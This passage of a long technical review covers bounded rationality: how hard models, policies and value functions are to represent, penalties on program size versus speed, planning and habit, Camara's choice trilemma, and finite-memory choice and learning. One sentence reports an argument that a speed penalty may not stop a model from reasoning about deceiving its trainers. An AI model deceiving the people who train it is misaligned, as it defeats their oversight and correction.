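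Their theorem also concerns the worst case, while the bounded optimum depends on the cases an agent meets. A large random formula with as many variables as clauses almost certainly has a satisfying assignment, and simple rules usually find one. An agent that met only such formulas could always try one of those rules and score nearly as well as an agent with unlimited time.

In another of Feng and Zhong's problems, the policy is easy to compute and only the value is hard. The agent sees a circuit with known inputs, evaluates one gate at a time, and is rewarded if the final output is 1. The policy can pick any gate whose inputs are ready. Predicting the reward requires evaluating the whole circuit, which is P-complete. P-complete problems are among the hardest that a computer can solve in polynomial time, and researchers believe that doing many steps at once can't speed them up much.

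Feng and Zhong conclude that the model tends to be easiest to represent, followed by the policy and then the value function. They prove in general that the value function is no easier to represent than the policy if the number of actions is at most polynomial, because an agent that knows the value of each action can choose the best. The model isn't always easier to represent than the policy. In a world with complicated transitions and no rewards, every policy is optimal, but the model may be enormous. Feng and Zhong call such cases untypical, but milder ones seem common. Dong and colleagues point out that parts of a state may be very hard to predict and have no effect on reward. A thermostat needs only the room's temperature, even though the temperature depends on the weather.

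### Measurements on simulated robots

Both groups used MuJoCo, a physics simulator in which programs learn to control simple robots, to test whether the same ordering holds outside constructed examples. Zhu and colleagues used five of its standard tasks, which involve balancing a pole and moving robots with one or more legs. They trained an agent on each task and recorded how it behaved, then trained separate networks of the same size to predict the next state, the reward and the trained agent's Q-values. In the main comparison, each network had two hidden layers of 32 neurons. They measured each network's mean squared error relative to the size of the quantity it predicted.

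In all five tasks, the error was much larger for the Q-function than for the transitions and rewards. This held for networks with one to three hidden layers and 16 to 128 neurons per layer. It also held when Zhu and colleagues estimated the Q-values from the rewards the agent went on to receive, which avoids a known bias in learned Q-functions.

Feng and Zhong added the policy to the comparison and used four tasks, including three from the earlier comparison. They trained networks of several sizes on 30,000 to 300,000 recorded steps. In every case the error was largest for the value function, smaller for the policy, and smallest for the transitions and rewards.

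These measurements support the ordering, but they probably understate how hard it is to model the world well enough for planning. One step of the simulator covers a small fraction of a second, so much of the next state can be copied from the present one. A planner must chain many predictions, and their errors add up. Both groups also tested the networks on situations that a trained agent meets when it acts well, but a planner has to predict what would happen if it did something else.

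Dong and colleagues tested planning in a random one-dimensional world where the best policy had 765 pieces and the Q-function about 40,000. A program that learned only a Q-function did not come close to the best score, even with 16,384 hidden neurons and a million practice runs. When the agent used a learned model to look three steps ahead before consulting its Q-function, it came close. Other worlds also had complex optimal policies. Of 1,000 worlds whose transition rules were random piecewise linear functions with at most four pieces, 8.6% had optimal policies with more than 100 pieces. When the rules were designed to fluctuate more, 68.7% had optimal policies with more than 1,000 pieces.

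In MuJoCo, looking four steps ahead clearly helped a humanoid robot move but made little difference in simpler tasks. Dong and colleagues also tried several harder robot tasks, such as turning a cube with a robot hand. Planning let the agent learn these tasks from less experience, but adding a planner did not raise the score of an agent that already had enough experience without one. They had not found a realistic task whose optimal Q-function was too complicated for a large enough network. In these tasks, a model saved learning time, but there is no evidence that the best final program needed one.

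### Penalties on size and on speed

Whether training produces a planner may depend on whether it favours short programs or fast ones. In *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues (2019) argue that a penalty on description length favours programs that search among possible actions or plans for one that scores well by some internal objective. They argue that a penalty on running time instead favours heuristics worked out in advance.

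Their example is a program that must find its way through one long maze. It could contain a list of every turn, or a general method that takes any maze as input and searches for a path. Suppose the method takes 2,000 bits and each junction offers two directions. The list is then shorter only if the route has fewer than 2,000 junctions. For a longer route, a strong enough preference for short programs would select the general method, which can solve every maze, even if training contained only one. The list is faster for routes of any length because it gives each turn without exploring dead ends.

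Hubinger and colleagues also give a simple model of how varied tasks favour search. They measure optimisation in bits, where each bit halves the set of remaining candidates. Training supplies *P* bits in total. There are *N* kinds of situation, and each needs a completely different policy. It takes *f(x)* bits of training to produce a program that can do *x* bits of optimisation for itself when it runs. The rest of the training goes into tuning responses and has to be divided among the *N* situations. Each situation therefore receives

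(P − f(x))/N + x

bits of optimisation, and training should choose the *x* that makes this largest.

Suppose *P* is 1,000 and *f(x)* is 10*x*. A million evaluations per decision are enough for about 20 bits of blind search. With 5 kinds of situation, tuning alone gives each 1,000/5 = 200 bits, while a program with 20 bits of search gives 800/5 + 20 = 180. With 100 kinds of situation, tuning alone gives only 10 bits and the searching program gives 28. If the agent has time for only 1,000 evaluations, it can do about 10 bits of search, and the searching program's total for 100 kinds of situation falls to 19 bits. The model also leaves out heuristics that work in many situations at once, such as the rule for switching off lamps, which would make tuning more effective than the formula implies.

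*From Grind to Grasp* offers a way to put both penalties on one scale. Let *W* be the total work a program does over a set of tasks, |*z*| the length of the code it keeps, and γ the price of a unit of length, measured in work. The best code to keep is the one that minimises

W + γ|z|.

Any code worth keeping must then save at least γ|*z*| units of work. If storing a bit counts as much as 10 evaluations, the table for the 20-bit world has to save about 21 million evaluations. It saves about a million per decision, so it makes up for its storage after 20 decisions, not counting the work of filling it. An agent would have to use the table for the 60-bit world 22 trillion times to make up for its storage, which would take about 700,000 years at one decision per second.

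Hubinger and colleagues also conjecture, though they warn that this is speculative, that neither the smallest nor the shallowest Boolean circuit for a problem performs a search. This is compatible with their claim about short programs, because a program can store one step of a search and repeat it a million times, while a circuit has no loops and needs separate gates for every repetition. The size of a circuit is therefore closer to a program's running time than to its length. The same is true of a neural network that passes its input once through a fixed series of layers, unless the layers share weights. Limiting the size of such a network limits its time as well as its memory, and does not clearly favour search.

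A heavy penalty on time may not eliminate search either. *Are minimal circuits deceptive?* argues that such a penalty would not necessarily prevent a model from reasoning about how to deceive the people who train it, because the task may itself be to learn new tasks (meta-learning). Precomputed answers are of little use to an agent that only learns what the problem is while it is running.

How computing time is divided between training and use also matters. Hubinger and colleagues observed in 2019 that developers used far more computation to train most models than to run them, which favours putting the work into training. They thought chess was an exception because it has so many positions that a good player plausibly has to search. But *From Grind to Grasp* cites a neural network that learned from the values a chess engine's search had assigned to moves. The network keeps a compressed version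 of those results and plays strongly without running that search when it chooses a move.

### Planning and habit in one agent

An agent can use both methods, and psychologists have found evidence that animals do. In a typical experiment, a hungry rat learns to press a lever for food. The experimenters then make the food unattractive, for example by letting the rat eat its fill, and test whether it still presses when the lever no longer delivers food. A moderately trained rat presses less, as if it predicts that the lever leads to food and checks whether it wants the food now. A rat with much more training often keeps pressing, as if it has stored a value for pressing the lever but not the reason for it.

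Nathaniel Daw, Yael Niv and Peter Dayan proposed in 2005 that two systems in the brain compete for control. One plans by searching a tree of predicted consequences, and the other looks up stored values. Each tracks how uncertain its estimates are, and the system with the more certain estimates controls the action. Early in training, that is the planner, because it can combine a few observations into predictions about many sequences of actions. The stored values need more experience, since information about a reward passes back only gradually to the actions that led to it. With long training the stored values become accurate, while the planner still makes approximation errors that build up with each step of the search. Control then passes to the stored values, and behavior becomes habitual. The theory also explains why actions close to the reward stay sensitive to its value for longer. The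 search from those actions has fewer steps, so less error builds up.

In this theory, the drawback of planning appears as error. In 2011, Mehdi Keramati, Amir Dezfouli and Payam Piray published a model in which the drawback is explicitly time. Their agent plans only if the expected benefit of knowing the true values of its actions exceeds the reward it would lose while thinking. If planning takes τ seconds and the agent has been earning an average of R units of reward per second, it would lose R × τ units.

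For example, suppose stored values put action A at exactly 10 and action B at either 4 or 12, with equal probability. Without planning, the agent takes A, because B is worth 8 on average. Planning would reveal B's true value, and half the time the agent would gain 2 by switching to B, so the expected benefit of planning is 1. If planning takes 2 seconds and the agent earns 0.3 units per second, it forgoes 0.6 units while planning, so it should plan. If it earns 0.6 per second, it would forgo 1.2, so it should act from habit. With more experience, the stored values become more certain, the benefit of planning falls, and the agent becomes faster and less flexible, as the rats do.

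The agent in this model assumes that planning would give it perfect information, and the model doesn't count the time taken to decide whether to plan. Counting all such time would lead to the regress that Russell and Subramanian avoided by judging whole programs. On their definition, a program that switches between planning and habit by a fixed rule requiring little computation could be the bounded optimum for some machine and environment. Neither theory of the brain includes a proof that its rule is the best.

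Planning and habit can also contribute to the same decision. In 2016 Keramati, Peter Smittenaar, Raymond Dolan and Dayan gave people a task with three successive choices. The results fitted a strategy of planning some number of steps ahead and then using stored values for the rest, which is also how the planner of Dong and colleagues works. When people had less time to choose, they switched to stored values after fewer steps.

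## Limited time and the expected-utility axioms

An agent may know exactly what it wants and have an accurate model of the world, but lack the time to find its best option. *Computationally Tractable Choice* (Camara, 2021) provides the strongest formal evidence that coherence does not carry over from unlimited agents to limited ones. It shows that for many objectives, given certain conjectures about computation, an agent with limited time must either break the expected-utility axioms or accept that in some situations it will earn almost none of what it could have earned.

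### Many decisions at once

In Camara's model, the agent makes *n* decisions, such as what to do with each of *n* assets. Each decision has its own short list of options, and the agent's choice in one decision doesn't restrict its choices in the others. An option is a lottery that pays between 0 and 1, depending on the state of the world. Payments from different decisions can depend on the same state, so they may be correlated. The agent's utility depends on the whole list of payments, x = (x₁, …, xₙ).

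Camara calls the set of all combinations a product menu. For 100 decisions with two options each, the menu's description lists only 200 options, but the menu contains 2^100 combinations, or about 10^30. A Turing machine, the standard mathematical model of a computer, reads the description and outputs a choice. The choice rule is tractable if the machine's running time grows at most polynomially with the length of the description. The rule must also cover every menu of two lotteries. If the agent is coherent, its choices from those menus determine its utility function, except for the zero point and unit.

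Tractability restricts the choice rule as a whole, not any single choice. An agent can always memorise the best choices from a finite list of menus, but the difficulty is choosing well from every menu, however long.

### When the decisions are interchangeable

An investor has two assets that depend on the same coin toss, and chooses whether each one pays 1 on heads or 1 on tails. The investor's utility is the square root of total income, so extra income matters less the more there is. If both assets pay on heads, total income is 2 half the time and 0 otherwise, and expected utility is √2/2, or about 0.71. If one pays on heads and the other on tails, total income is always 1, so expected utility is 1. The investor should hedge, but can only discover this by considering the two decisions together.

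With many assets, the best hedge can be very hard to find. Suppose one pair of assets is picked at random from a list, and only those two assets pay, again on heads or tails. A pair contributes 1 to the average if its assets have different settings and 0.71 if they have the same one. To maximise expected utility, the investor must divide the assets into two groups in a way that splits as many of the listed pairs as possible. This is the maximum-cut problem, which is NP-hard, meaning at least as hard as any NP-complete problem. If P ≠ NP, as conjectured, no polynomial-time method solves it.

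Camara's first theorem extends this to every symmetric utility function, meaning one that treats all the decisions alike. If P ≠ NP, maximising expected utility is tractable only if utility is a sum of separate terms,

u(x) = f(x₁) + f(x₂) + … + f(xₙ).

If a symmetric utility is not such a sum, then for some payments *a* and *b*, u(a, a) + u(b, b) differs from u(a, b) + u(b, a), with the other payments held fixed. For the investor, with *a* = 0 and *b* = 1, the two totals are 1.41 and 2. Camara uses any such difference to build menus that encode an NP-hard logic problem. Given many statements of the form "v₁ is true or v₂ is false", the problem is to choose truth values that make as many of them true as possible (or as few, if the difference has the opposite sign).

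An agent whose utility is a sum with one term per decision can make each decision separately. In the example above, it would examine 200 options instead of 10^30 combinations. Economists call this narrow choice bracketing, and experiments have often found that people do it. If an investor cares only about total income, utility can be such a sum only if it is proportional to that total, apart from a constant. The investor must then be risk-neutral, which means indifferent between a gamble and a certain payment equal to its average payoff. Such an investor has no reason to hedge in the coin example.

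### When the decisions differ

Some utilities that are not symmetric can be maximized quickly even though one choice affects the value of others. Camara gives the example of someone who chooses where to live and how much to buy of many products. Petrol is worth more in Los Angeles and snow boots in Chicago, but for a given home, each product's value is independent of the others. The person can therefore choose each product separately for each possible home and then compare homes. With five homes and 100 products that have five options each, this takes about 2,500 evaluations, compared with about 4 × 10^70 for checking every combination. Camara calls this type of procedure dynamic choice bracketing.

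A graph can measure how much the decisions interact. It has a dot for each decision, and two dots are linked unless utility splits into one part that ignores the first decision and another that ignores the second. The graph's Hadwiger number is the size of the largest group of dots, all linked to one another, that can be left after deleting dots or merging linked ones. In the example of choosing a home, this number is 2, however many products there are. For an investor who cares about the square root of total income, it is *n*, because every pair of assets interacts. A utility is Hadwiger separable if its Hadwiger number grows no faster than the logarithm of *n*.

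Camara's second theorem is that a coherent and tractable choice rule must have a Hadwiger separable utility. The proof shows that *d* dots with links between every pair can encode a logical problem with *d* variables. If *d* grows faster than log *n*, a rule that runs in polynomial time would solve such problems fast enough to refute a conjecture called the non-uniform exponential time hypothesis. The theorem also covers machines that receive advice, a string of polynomial length prepared for all menus of a given size. It therefore applies even to an agent that evolution or a designer has adapted to problems of a known size.

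The third theorem is the converse, that expected utility is tractable to maximise, given advice, whenever utility is Hadwiger separable. This is too strong. A counterexample is a map drawn on squared paper, where each square is a decision among three colours and utility is the sum, over all pairs of adjoining squares, of the product of their two payments. The interaction graph is a flat grid, so its Hadwiger number never exceeds 4. But one can arrange the states and payments so that two adjoining squares of the same country add to expected utility only if their colours match, and squares on opposite sides of a border only if their colours differ. An agent that maximised expected utility would then solve the NP-complete problem of whether three colours are enough for the map.

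Camara notes that earlier algorithms of this kind need a stronger condition, small treewidth, which requires the graph to be close to a tree. The home-buyer's graph meets this condition. The error means that even fewer preferences are both coherent and tractable than Camara claims, but it does not affect the second theorem or the trilemma below.

### The choice trilemma

An agent whose objective has too many interactions can't maximise it exactly in polynomial time. Camara therefore compares choice rules by the fraction of the best possible expected score that they guarantee on every product menu. For a large class of objectives, no rule that is both tractable and coherent guarantees any fixed fraction, however small, as the number of decisions grows. A tractable rule that breaks the axioms can guarantee at least half of the best possible expected score. Camara calls this a trilemma because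 a rule can be any two of tractable, coherent and approximately optimal, but not all three.

The square root of total income belongs to this class. A tractable and coherent rule has its own utility function, which ignores most interactions, so there is always a large set of assets whose payments that utility evaluates separately. Take 100 such assets and 102 equally likely states. For each asset the agent chooses between two options:

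- the lone option, which pays 1 in a single state that no other asset's lone option shares;
- the crowded option, which pays 1 in the last two states, the same two for every asset.

The crowded option is twice as likely to pay as the lone one, so the rule picks it for every asset. (If the rule's utility falls when a payment rises, a similar menu makes it choose to receive nothing.) Total income is then 100 in two states and zero in the rest, for an expected score of (2/102) × √100, or 0.196. The best combination, one crowded option and 99 lone ones, yields an income of 1 in all but one of the 102 states and scores 0.990. The coherent rule therefore gets 20% of the best score. With 10,000 assets it would get 2%.

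The rule that guarantees half is a greedy algorithm. It makes the decisions in order, each time choosing the option with the highest expected score given its earlier choices, as if later decisions would add no income. For the first asset, the crowded option scores 2/102 and the lone option 1/102, so it takes the crowded one. For the second, another crowded option would raise income from 1 to 2 in two states, which adds 2 × (√2 − 1)/102, or 0.83/102. The lone option adds 1/102, so the algorithm takes the lone option for this asset and for the other 98, which gives the best combination on this menu.

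The algorithm can do worse on other menus, but it always achieves at least half the best possible score. Suppose that after the algorithm finished, the agent also received all the payments from the best combination. The agent's score would then be at least the best possible. Because income has diminishing returns, each extra option would add no more than it would have added when the algorithm made the corresponding decision, and the algorithm's choice at that point added at least as much. Together, the extra options would therefore add no more than the algorithm's score, so the best possible score is at most twice the algorithm's.

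The greedy algorithm breaks the continuity axiom. Ties aside, it treats the first asset as infinitely more important than the second, the second as infinitely more important than the third, and so on. Let A be an income of 1 from the first asset, B an income of 1 from the second, and C nothing. The implied ranking is A, then B, then C. Continuity requires some lottery over A and C to rank between B and C, but none does, because any chance of A, however small, ranks above B. The ranking still satisfies completeness, transitivity and independence, and continuity is the axiom for which Gustafsson found only an argument that comes close to a money pump.

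Camara replies that the trilemma does not depend on this algorithm. An agent could run both the greedy algorithm and a coherent rule and take the better result. It would never do worse than the coherent rule, but its choices would fit different utilities on different menus. When the objective is the largest single payment, a randomised algorithm guarantees 1 − 1/e of the optimum, or about 63%. These examples show that improving on the greedy algorithm may break more axioms, but the theorem requires only that at least one fail.

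The guarantee of half also applies only to product menus. An agent offered just two lotteries has time to calculate the expected score of each. Suppose it does that for pairs and uses the greedy algorithm for large menus. Its preferences between any two lotteries then follow a consistent objective. It still breaks the axioms because it cannot always find the option on a large menu that best serves that objective, and sometimes takes one that it would reject in a direct comparison with another option on the menu.

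### The hardness assumptions after October 2026

The conjectures behind these theorems all concern 3-SAT, the problem of satisfying a formula with three conditions per clause, which Feng and Zhong also used. P ≠ NP implies that no machine solves 3-SAT in polynomial time. Under the stronger conjecture NP ⊄ P/poly, no machine can do so even with advice of polynomial length. Under the non-uniform exponential time hypothesis, which is stronger still, no machine with such advice solves 3-SAT with *n* variables in subexponential time, meaning time 2^s for an *s* that grows more slowly than *n*.

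| Result | Assumption | Standing in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| A tractable symmetric utility is a sum | P ≠ NP | Unproved, not refuted |
| A tractable utility is Hadwiger separable | Non-uniform exponential time hypothesis | False |
| Choice trilemma | NP ⊄ P/poly | Unproved, not refuted |

In October 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic each published a subexponential algorithm for 3-SAT. *ETH is Dead, Long Live SH* (Brunner, Demaine et al., 2026) reports that the exponent in the running time is proportional to n × log log n / √(log n), which grows slightly more slowly than *n*. This refuted the exponential time hypothesis. It also refuted the non-uniform version, because a machine that receives advice can ignore it.

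*Truly Subquadratic 3SUM and Truly Subcubic APSP* (Alman and Vassilevska Williams, 2026) refuted two other hypotheses in the same month by giving faster algorithms for finding three numbers that sum to zero and for finding shortest paths. Camara's theorems use neither hypothesis, but the consequences for results that do are similar. *Beyond 3SUM-Hardness for Geometric Problems* (Fischer, 2026) explains that a reduction from one problem to another stays correct, but is no longer evidence that the second is hard once the first turns out to be easier than expected. Camara's construction still turns a fast enough chooser into a subexponential algorithm for 3-SAT, but such algorithms are now known to exist. The second theorem's conclusion has therefore lost its support, although it could still be true.

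A slightly weaker version may still hold. Brunner and colleagues propose replacing the refuted hypothesis with an older one, the Satisfiability Hypothesis. They prove it equivalent to the claim that no algorithm solves 3-SAT in time 2^(n^(1−ε)), for any constant ε above zero. The new algorithms are too slow to contradict this claim. If the Satisfiability Hypothesis also holds for machines with advice, Camara's construction implies that the Hadwiger number of a tractable utility cannot grow as fast as, for example, (log *n*)^1.01.

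Camara states the trilemma under NP ⊄ P/poly, but the printed proof leaves a gap by using the logarithmic bound from the second theorem. The gap can be closed because Camara also shows that NP ⊄ P/poly by itself prevents the Hadwiger number from growing like any fixed power of *n*, even *n*^0.01. That leaves enough assets without interactions for the guaranteed fraction to still shrink to zero, though a little more slowly. For a rule that treats all assets alike, the first theorem applies directly and P ≠ NP is enough.

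The remaining assumptions are weaker than the refuted exponential time hypothesis, and the new algorithms are far from polynomial. In a 2018 poll that Camara cites, 88% of theoretical computer scientists believed that P ≠ NP. But hundreds of published results had relied on the exponential time hypothesis, so wide acceptance is only limited evidence that an assumption is true. The refutation makes no difference to choices of realistic size. *Lowered crossover points of Anthropic's subexponential 3-SAT algorithm* (2026) estimates that algorithms of this type gain nothing on general 3-SAT problems with fewer than about 2^6000 variables.

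### Why finite evidence never reveals the limit

Echenique, Golovin and Wierman reached a seemingly opposite conclusion in *A Revealed Preference Approach to Computational Complexity in Economics* (2010). In the standard theory they studied, a consumer buys the best bundle of goods that a budget allows, which is computationally hard to find for some utility functions. But they proved that if any utility function explains a finite set of observed purchases, then an easily maximised one also explains them. Computational limits therefore have no observable consequences for that theory. In the version published in 2011, they add that economists assume only that consumers behave as if they were maximising something, and that behaving this way may be easier than solving the hardest version of the problem.

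The two results are compatible because Echenique, Golovin and Wierman can pick any utility function that fits a finite record of choices, whereas Camara starts with a complete rule for choosing from infinitely many menus. That rule includes enough choices between pairs of lotteries to determine the utility function.

To illustrate the difference, suppose an observer sees the investor choose perfectly from many menus with up to 30 assets and two options for each. A utility equal to the square root of total income explains these choices. So does one that takes the square root of income from the first 30 assets and then adds the income from every later asset. To maximise this second utility, an agent can search the 2^30 (about a billion) combinations for the first 30 assets, then take each later one separately. The search doesn't grow with the number of later assets, so the second utility is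 tractable to maximise. To rule it out, the observer must see larger menus or assume that the investor treats all assets alike.

A finite record of an agent's choices therefore cannot show that the agent is more coherent than polynomial time allows. Camara's theorems also cannot show that an agent will be incoherent on the finite set of menus it faces.

### Worst cases, real machines and separate concerns

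Hardness results of this kind concern the worst case. Camara argues in *Tractable Choice* that the demand for perfection comes from the definition of rationality, not the definition of tractability. If an algorithm needs a minute for 99% of menus and a year for the rest, an agent could stop it after a minute and choose something inferior if it has no answer yet. This agent is tractable and nearly always optimal, but it isn't strictly coherent, because the axioms allow no exceptions.

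The reply defends the theorems about exact maximisation, but it also shows that a failure of coherence can be small. The bounded optimum is the program with the best average score, and an agent that errs on 1% of menus may still have an excellent average. The trilemma concerns a guarantee on every menu, so it does not prove that the bounded optimum breaks the axioms. Such a proof would require menus like the one with lone and crowded options to be common enough to matter to the average.

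When risks are independent, a tractable, coherent rule can come very close to the optimum. Suppose an agent chooses, for each of 100 assets, between 0.4 for certain and an independent 0.5 chance of 1. A risk-neutral agent takes every gamble and expects a total income of 50. Since the square root has diminishing returns, no choice can score more than √50, or about 7.071. The gambles score about 7.062, within 0.13% of that limit, because the total is rarely far from its average.

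Polynomial time is also only a rough stand-in for the limits of a real machine. A rule that takes *n*^100 steps for *n* decisions counts as tractable, although it would take about 10^30 steps for two decisions. Searching every combination is classed as intractable, although 20 decisions with two options each give only about a million combinations. Camara argues that a definition based on how the number of steps grows avoids having to specify how fast the agent thinks or how many decisions it faces, and that the number of decisions can be large, since a grocery shop alone offers hundreds of products.

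A lookup table could in principle hold a coherent answer to every menu that a machine with fixed memory can read, but it would quickly become too large to build. Even if 10 bits are enough to describe each option, there are 2^2000 possible menus with 100 decisions and two options each. The theorems are therefore a reasonable guide to large and varied menus, but they don't establish a size at which coherence must fail.

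Much may then depend on whether real objectives have many interactions. Camara describes a shopper who considers cereal, milk and jam together, but napkins separately. If the groups stay small, searching each one separately is fast and loses nothing. Total income is harder because every source of income affects the value of every other, and people seem to lose money by ignoring this. Camara cites experiments by Matthew Rabin and Georg Weizsäcker in which many people considered their gambles separately and ended up with combinations that were worse than another available combination at every level of income. A computer could search these few gambles instantly, so the experiments are evidence that people consider choices separately, but not that they do so because the computation is hard.

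## Limited memory and consistent choice

A 1981 American Airlines study found that 53% of travel agents' bookings were for the flight listed first on their screens. An agent who always picked the best flight would have ignored the order of the list. *Procedural Analysis of Choice Rules with Applications to Bounded Rationality* (Salant, 2011) cites the study and proves that an agent with too little memory can't ignore the order. Salant's theorems apply even to an agent with unlimited time, whereas Camara's trilemma comes from a shortage of time. The trilemma also depends on an unproved conjecture about computation, and Salant's theorems don't.

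### Choosing from a list

Salant's agent is an automaton, like Liu and Halpern's slot-machine player. It reads a list of options one at a time and can't go back. After each option it either stops and chooses, or moves to one of its internal states and reads on. If it reaches the end of the list, it must choose an option from it. It always sees the current option, but its state holds all its information about earlier ones. Salant measures the complexity of a choice rule by the number of states an automaton needs to follow it.

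With a single state, the automaton remembers nothing about the options it has passed. It can only treat some options as satisfactory, take the first satisfactory one it meets, and take the last option if it meets none. Herbert Simon called this satisficing. Suppose four options are worth 1, 2, 3 and 4, and the automaton treats anything worth at least 3 as satisfactory. It takes the 3 from the list (3, 4) and the 4 from (4, 3). Neither 1 nor 2 is satisfactory, so it takes the 2 from (1, 2) and the 1 from (2, 1).

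An agent that always takes the best of these four options needs three states. If it reads the 4 first, it can stop. If it reads 1, 2 or 3 first, it must go on, because a 4 may follow. It needs a different state for each of these three, because the list may end after one more option, a 1, and the agent must then choose the option it read first. Three states are enough, since each can record a different option as the best so far. In general, always choosing the best of *n* possible options, ranked without ties, takes *n* − 1 states.

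Salant then proves that no rule that ignores order is simpler. Suppose a rule makes the same choice from (*a*, *b*) as from (*b*, *a*), for every pair. At most one option can make the automaton stop immediately when it comes first in the list. If both *a* and *b* did, the automaton would choose whichever came first. No two of the other options can lead to the same state. If *a* and *b* did, and the rule chose *a* over *b*, the automaton would have to output *a* when it read *b* in that state. It would then output *a* for the list (*b*, *b*), which doesn't contain *a*. Every option except possibly one therefore needs its own state.

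Rules that ignore order in every list but don't always pick the top item of any fixed ranking need even more states. For example, a polite guest who always takes the second-best item has to keep track of two items at once.

This theorem supports the view that scarcity leads to coherence, since an agent that ignores order needs the fewest states when it follows one consistent ranking. But an agent doesn't have to ignore order, and with fewer than *n* − 1 states it can't ignore it.

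### The best rule for a given number of states

Salant's other main theorem describes the best rule for an agent with *K* states, when options arrive at random and the list has a fixed chance of ending after each one. The agent picks *K* − 1 options to remember if they appear. It starts with a threshold and takes the first other option above that threshold. When it meets one of the options it picked, it moves to a state that records that option, and its threshold rises. If the list ends, it takes the better of the recorded option and the last option on the list. Salant shows that rules of this form also minimise the worst possible loss.

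Suppose the options are worth 1 to 10 with equal probability, and the list has a one-in-ten chance of ending after each. Always choosing the best option requires nine states and scores 8.69 on average. The best one-state rule accepts only a 9 or a 10 and scores 8.07. The best two-state rule scores 8.32 by remembering an 8. Until an 8 appears, it accepts any 9 or 10 at once. After an 8, it waits for a 10, because reading on with the 8 in reserve yields about 9.1 on average.

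This rule chooses 9 from the list (8, 9), but 8 from (8, 9, 1). There is good reason to continue after reading the 9, but the rule has no state in which to record it. Adding a nearly worthless option to the end of the list therefore makes the rule choose something worse. An observer could call the one-state satisficer coherent by supposing it is indifferent among satisfactory options and breaks ties by position. That explanation is strained for the two-state rule, because it picks 9 over 8 from the pair in either order.

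The best two-state rule nevertheless includes this inconsistency, so an agent with that limit must be inconsistent to perform optimally. An inconsistency is an error if another rule within the same limit avoids it and scores higher. In the example with four equally likely options, taking a 3 at once is the best one-state policy only when the chance of the list ending after each option is more than one in three. When lists tend to be longer, the agent should wait for a 4, and choosing 3 from (3, 4) is an error. The better rule's choices still depend on order, but for other pairs, such as when it picks 2 from (3, 2) and 3 from (2, 3).

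Counting states also makes the memory limit look tighter than it is. Twenty bits can encode a million states, so an agent that can compare two options directly needs only 20 bits to remember the best of a million. The count does not include the rule for moving between states, which may take far more memory to store if the values of the options follow no pattern.

How hard it is to maximise utility also depends on the machine. *A Million Answers to Twenty Questions* (2008) shows that choosing by a checklist of desirable properties is nearly equivalent to maximising utility, and that the checklist can be short. Twenty yes-or-no properties can distinguish 2^20, or about a million, levels of utility. But an agent that eliminates options one property at a time has to look at the surviving options again for each property, which Salant's automaton can't do.

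### Beliefs that fit in a few states

Limited memory also affects what an agent can learn. In *Learning with Finite Memory*, Hellman and Cover (1970) considered an agent that must decide which of two hypotheses is true. For example, a coin lands heads either 60% or 40% of the time, and the two possibilities start out equally likely. An agent that could count tosses without limit would eventually be almost certain of the answer. Hellman and Cover's agent has only *m* memory states. Its next state depends on its present state and the latest toss, and the transition may be random.

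Let γ be the largest likelihood ratio that a single observation can provide, divided by the smallest. With equal starting probabilities, Hellman and Cover's formula for the lowest possible long-run error reduces to

1 / (1 + γ^((m − 1)/2)).

For the coin, the likelihood ratios are 1.5 for heads and 1/1.5 for tails, so γ is 2.25 and the error is 1/(1 + 1.5^(m − 1)). The error is 40% with two states, 16.5% with five and 0.2% with sixteen, and more tosses can't reduce it.

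An agent with five states shows how to approach this limit. Its states are in a row, and it moves up one state after heads and down one after tails, staying put if it is already at that end of the row. It guesses the 60% coin in the upper two states, the 40% coin in the lower two, and either one in the middle state. In the long run it is right 72.5% of the time.

The agent's guesses are most reliable at the two ends, so it gains by staying there longer. If it steps back from an end after only one in ten contrary tosses, chosen at random, it is right 81.4% of the time. As that fraction shrinks towards zero, accuracy approaches 83.5%. But if the agent never steps back, it gets stuck at whichever end it reaches first and is right only 69.2% of the time. Any chance of stepping back above zero can be improved by making it smaller, but not by making it zero, so there is generally no single best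 rule for an endless sequence.

Randomising helps this agent because it returns to the same state many times and can respond differently on different visits without having to remember them. The agent with one bit of memory and three signals acted only once, so randomising didn't help it. *On Memory Saved by Randomization* (Hellman and Cover, 1971) proves that the saving in memory can be arbitrarily large. For any number of states, there are problems where every deterministic rule with that many states does little better than guessing, while a randomised rule with two states is almost always right. But *The Effects of Randomization on Finite-Memory Decision Schemes* (Hellman, 1972) proves that for any one problem, a deterministic rule needs only a fixed number of extra bits to match a randomised one, however large the memory.

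### Why first impressions persist

Wilson (2014), in *Bounded Memory and Biases in Information Processing*, studied an agent that, after each signal, faces a small, fixed chance of having to decide. A best rule then exists. An earlier version, Wilson (2003), shows that when this chance is close to zero and the agent has at least three memory states, the best rule moves one step at a time through the middle states and almost always ignores contrary evidence in the end states.

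The order of the evidence therefore matters, although it wouldn't to an agent that followed Bayes' rule. With three states, the agent starts in the middle, and its first signal takes it to one end, where it may stay for a long time. In Wilson's example of polarisation, two agents have four states each, numbered from strongest belief in hypothesis L to strongest in H. One starts in state 2 and the other in state 3. Both then receive one signal for L followed by two for H. The first agent moves to state 1 and will probably ignore the two signals for H. The second drops to state 2, then climbs to state 4. Each ends up more convinced of its original view, although the evidence on balance favours H.

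Because the agent sometimes leaves the end states, the effect of early signals fades, and over a long enough sequence the most recent signals matter more. An agent that never changed its mind would plainly be making an error, as the fall from 83.5% to 69.2% shows. Ignoring evidence can also be an error if the agent expects to decide soon, because the case for ignoring it depends on a long wait. That case also depends on the truth staying fixed, since an agent in a changing world has more reason to respond to new signals.

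The agent's beliefs depend on the order of the evidence, but it is still consistent in some respects. When the five-state agent is at the top of the row, the probability that the coin favours heads is 83.5%, which is what Bayes' rule gives after four heads and no tails. Wilson proves that in any state the agent can't raise its expected payoff by departing from the optimal rule for one step, given the probabilities that the state implies. In the published version, Wilson describes each memory state as a player in a game and finds that all the players act as if they were maximising expected payoff in the same decision problem.

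Wilson compares the model with a 1979 experiment in which supporters and opponents of capital punishment read the same studies and mostly became more convinced of their original views. The similarity doesn't show that limited memory caused this. Sixteen states, or four bits, reduce the error for the coin to 0.2%. For a coin that lands heads 51% or 49% of the time, 116 states, which fit in seven bits, keep the error below 1%. The limit matters more to an agent that must form beliefs on many questions at once, since all those beliefs share its memory.

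### Intransitive choice and noise

Order effects are a mild inconsistency compared with preferring A to B, B to C and C to A. Tsetsos, Moran and colleagues (2016) argue in *Economic irrationality is optimal during noisy decision making* that even such a cycle can result from a process that makes decisions more accurate. In their model, a person compares two options one attribute at a time and keeps a running total for each option. On each attribute, the person counts the higher value in full but reduces the lower one by a fraction *w*. Tsetsos and colleagues call this selective integration.

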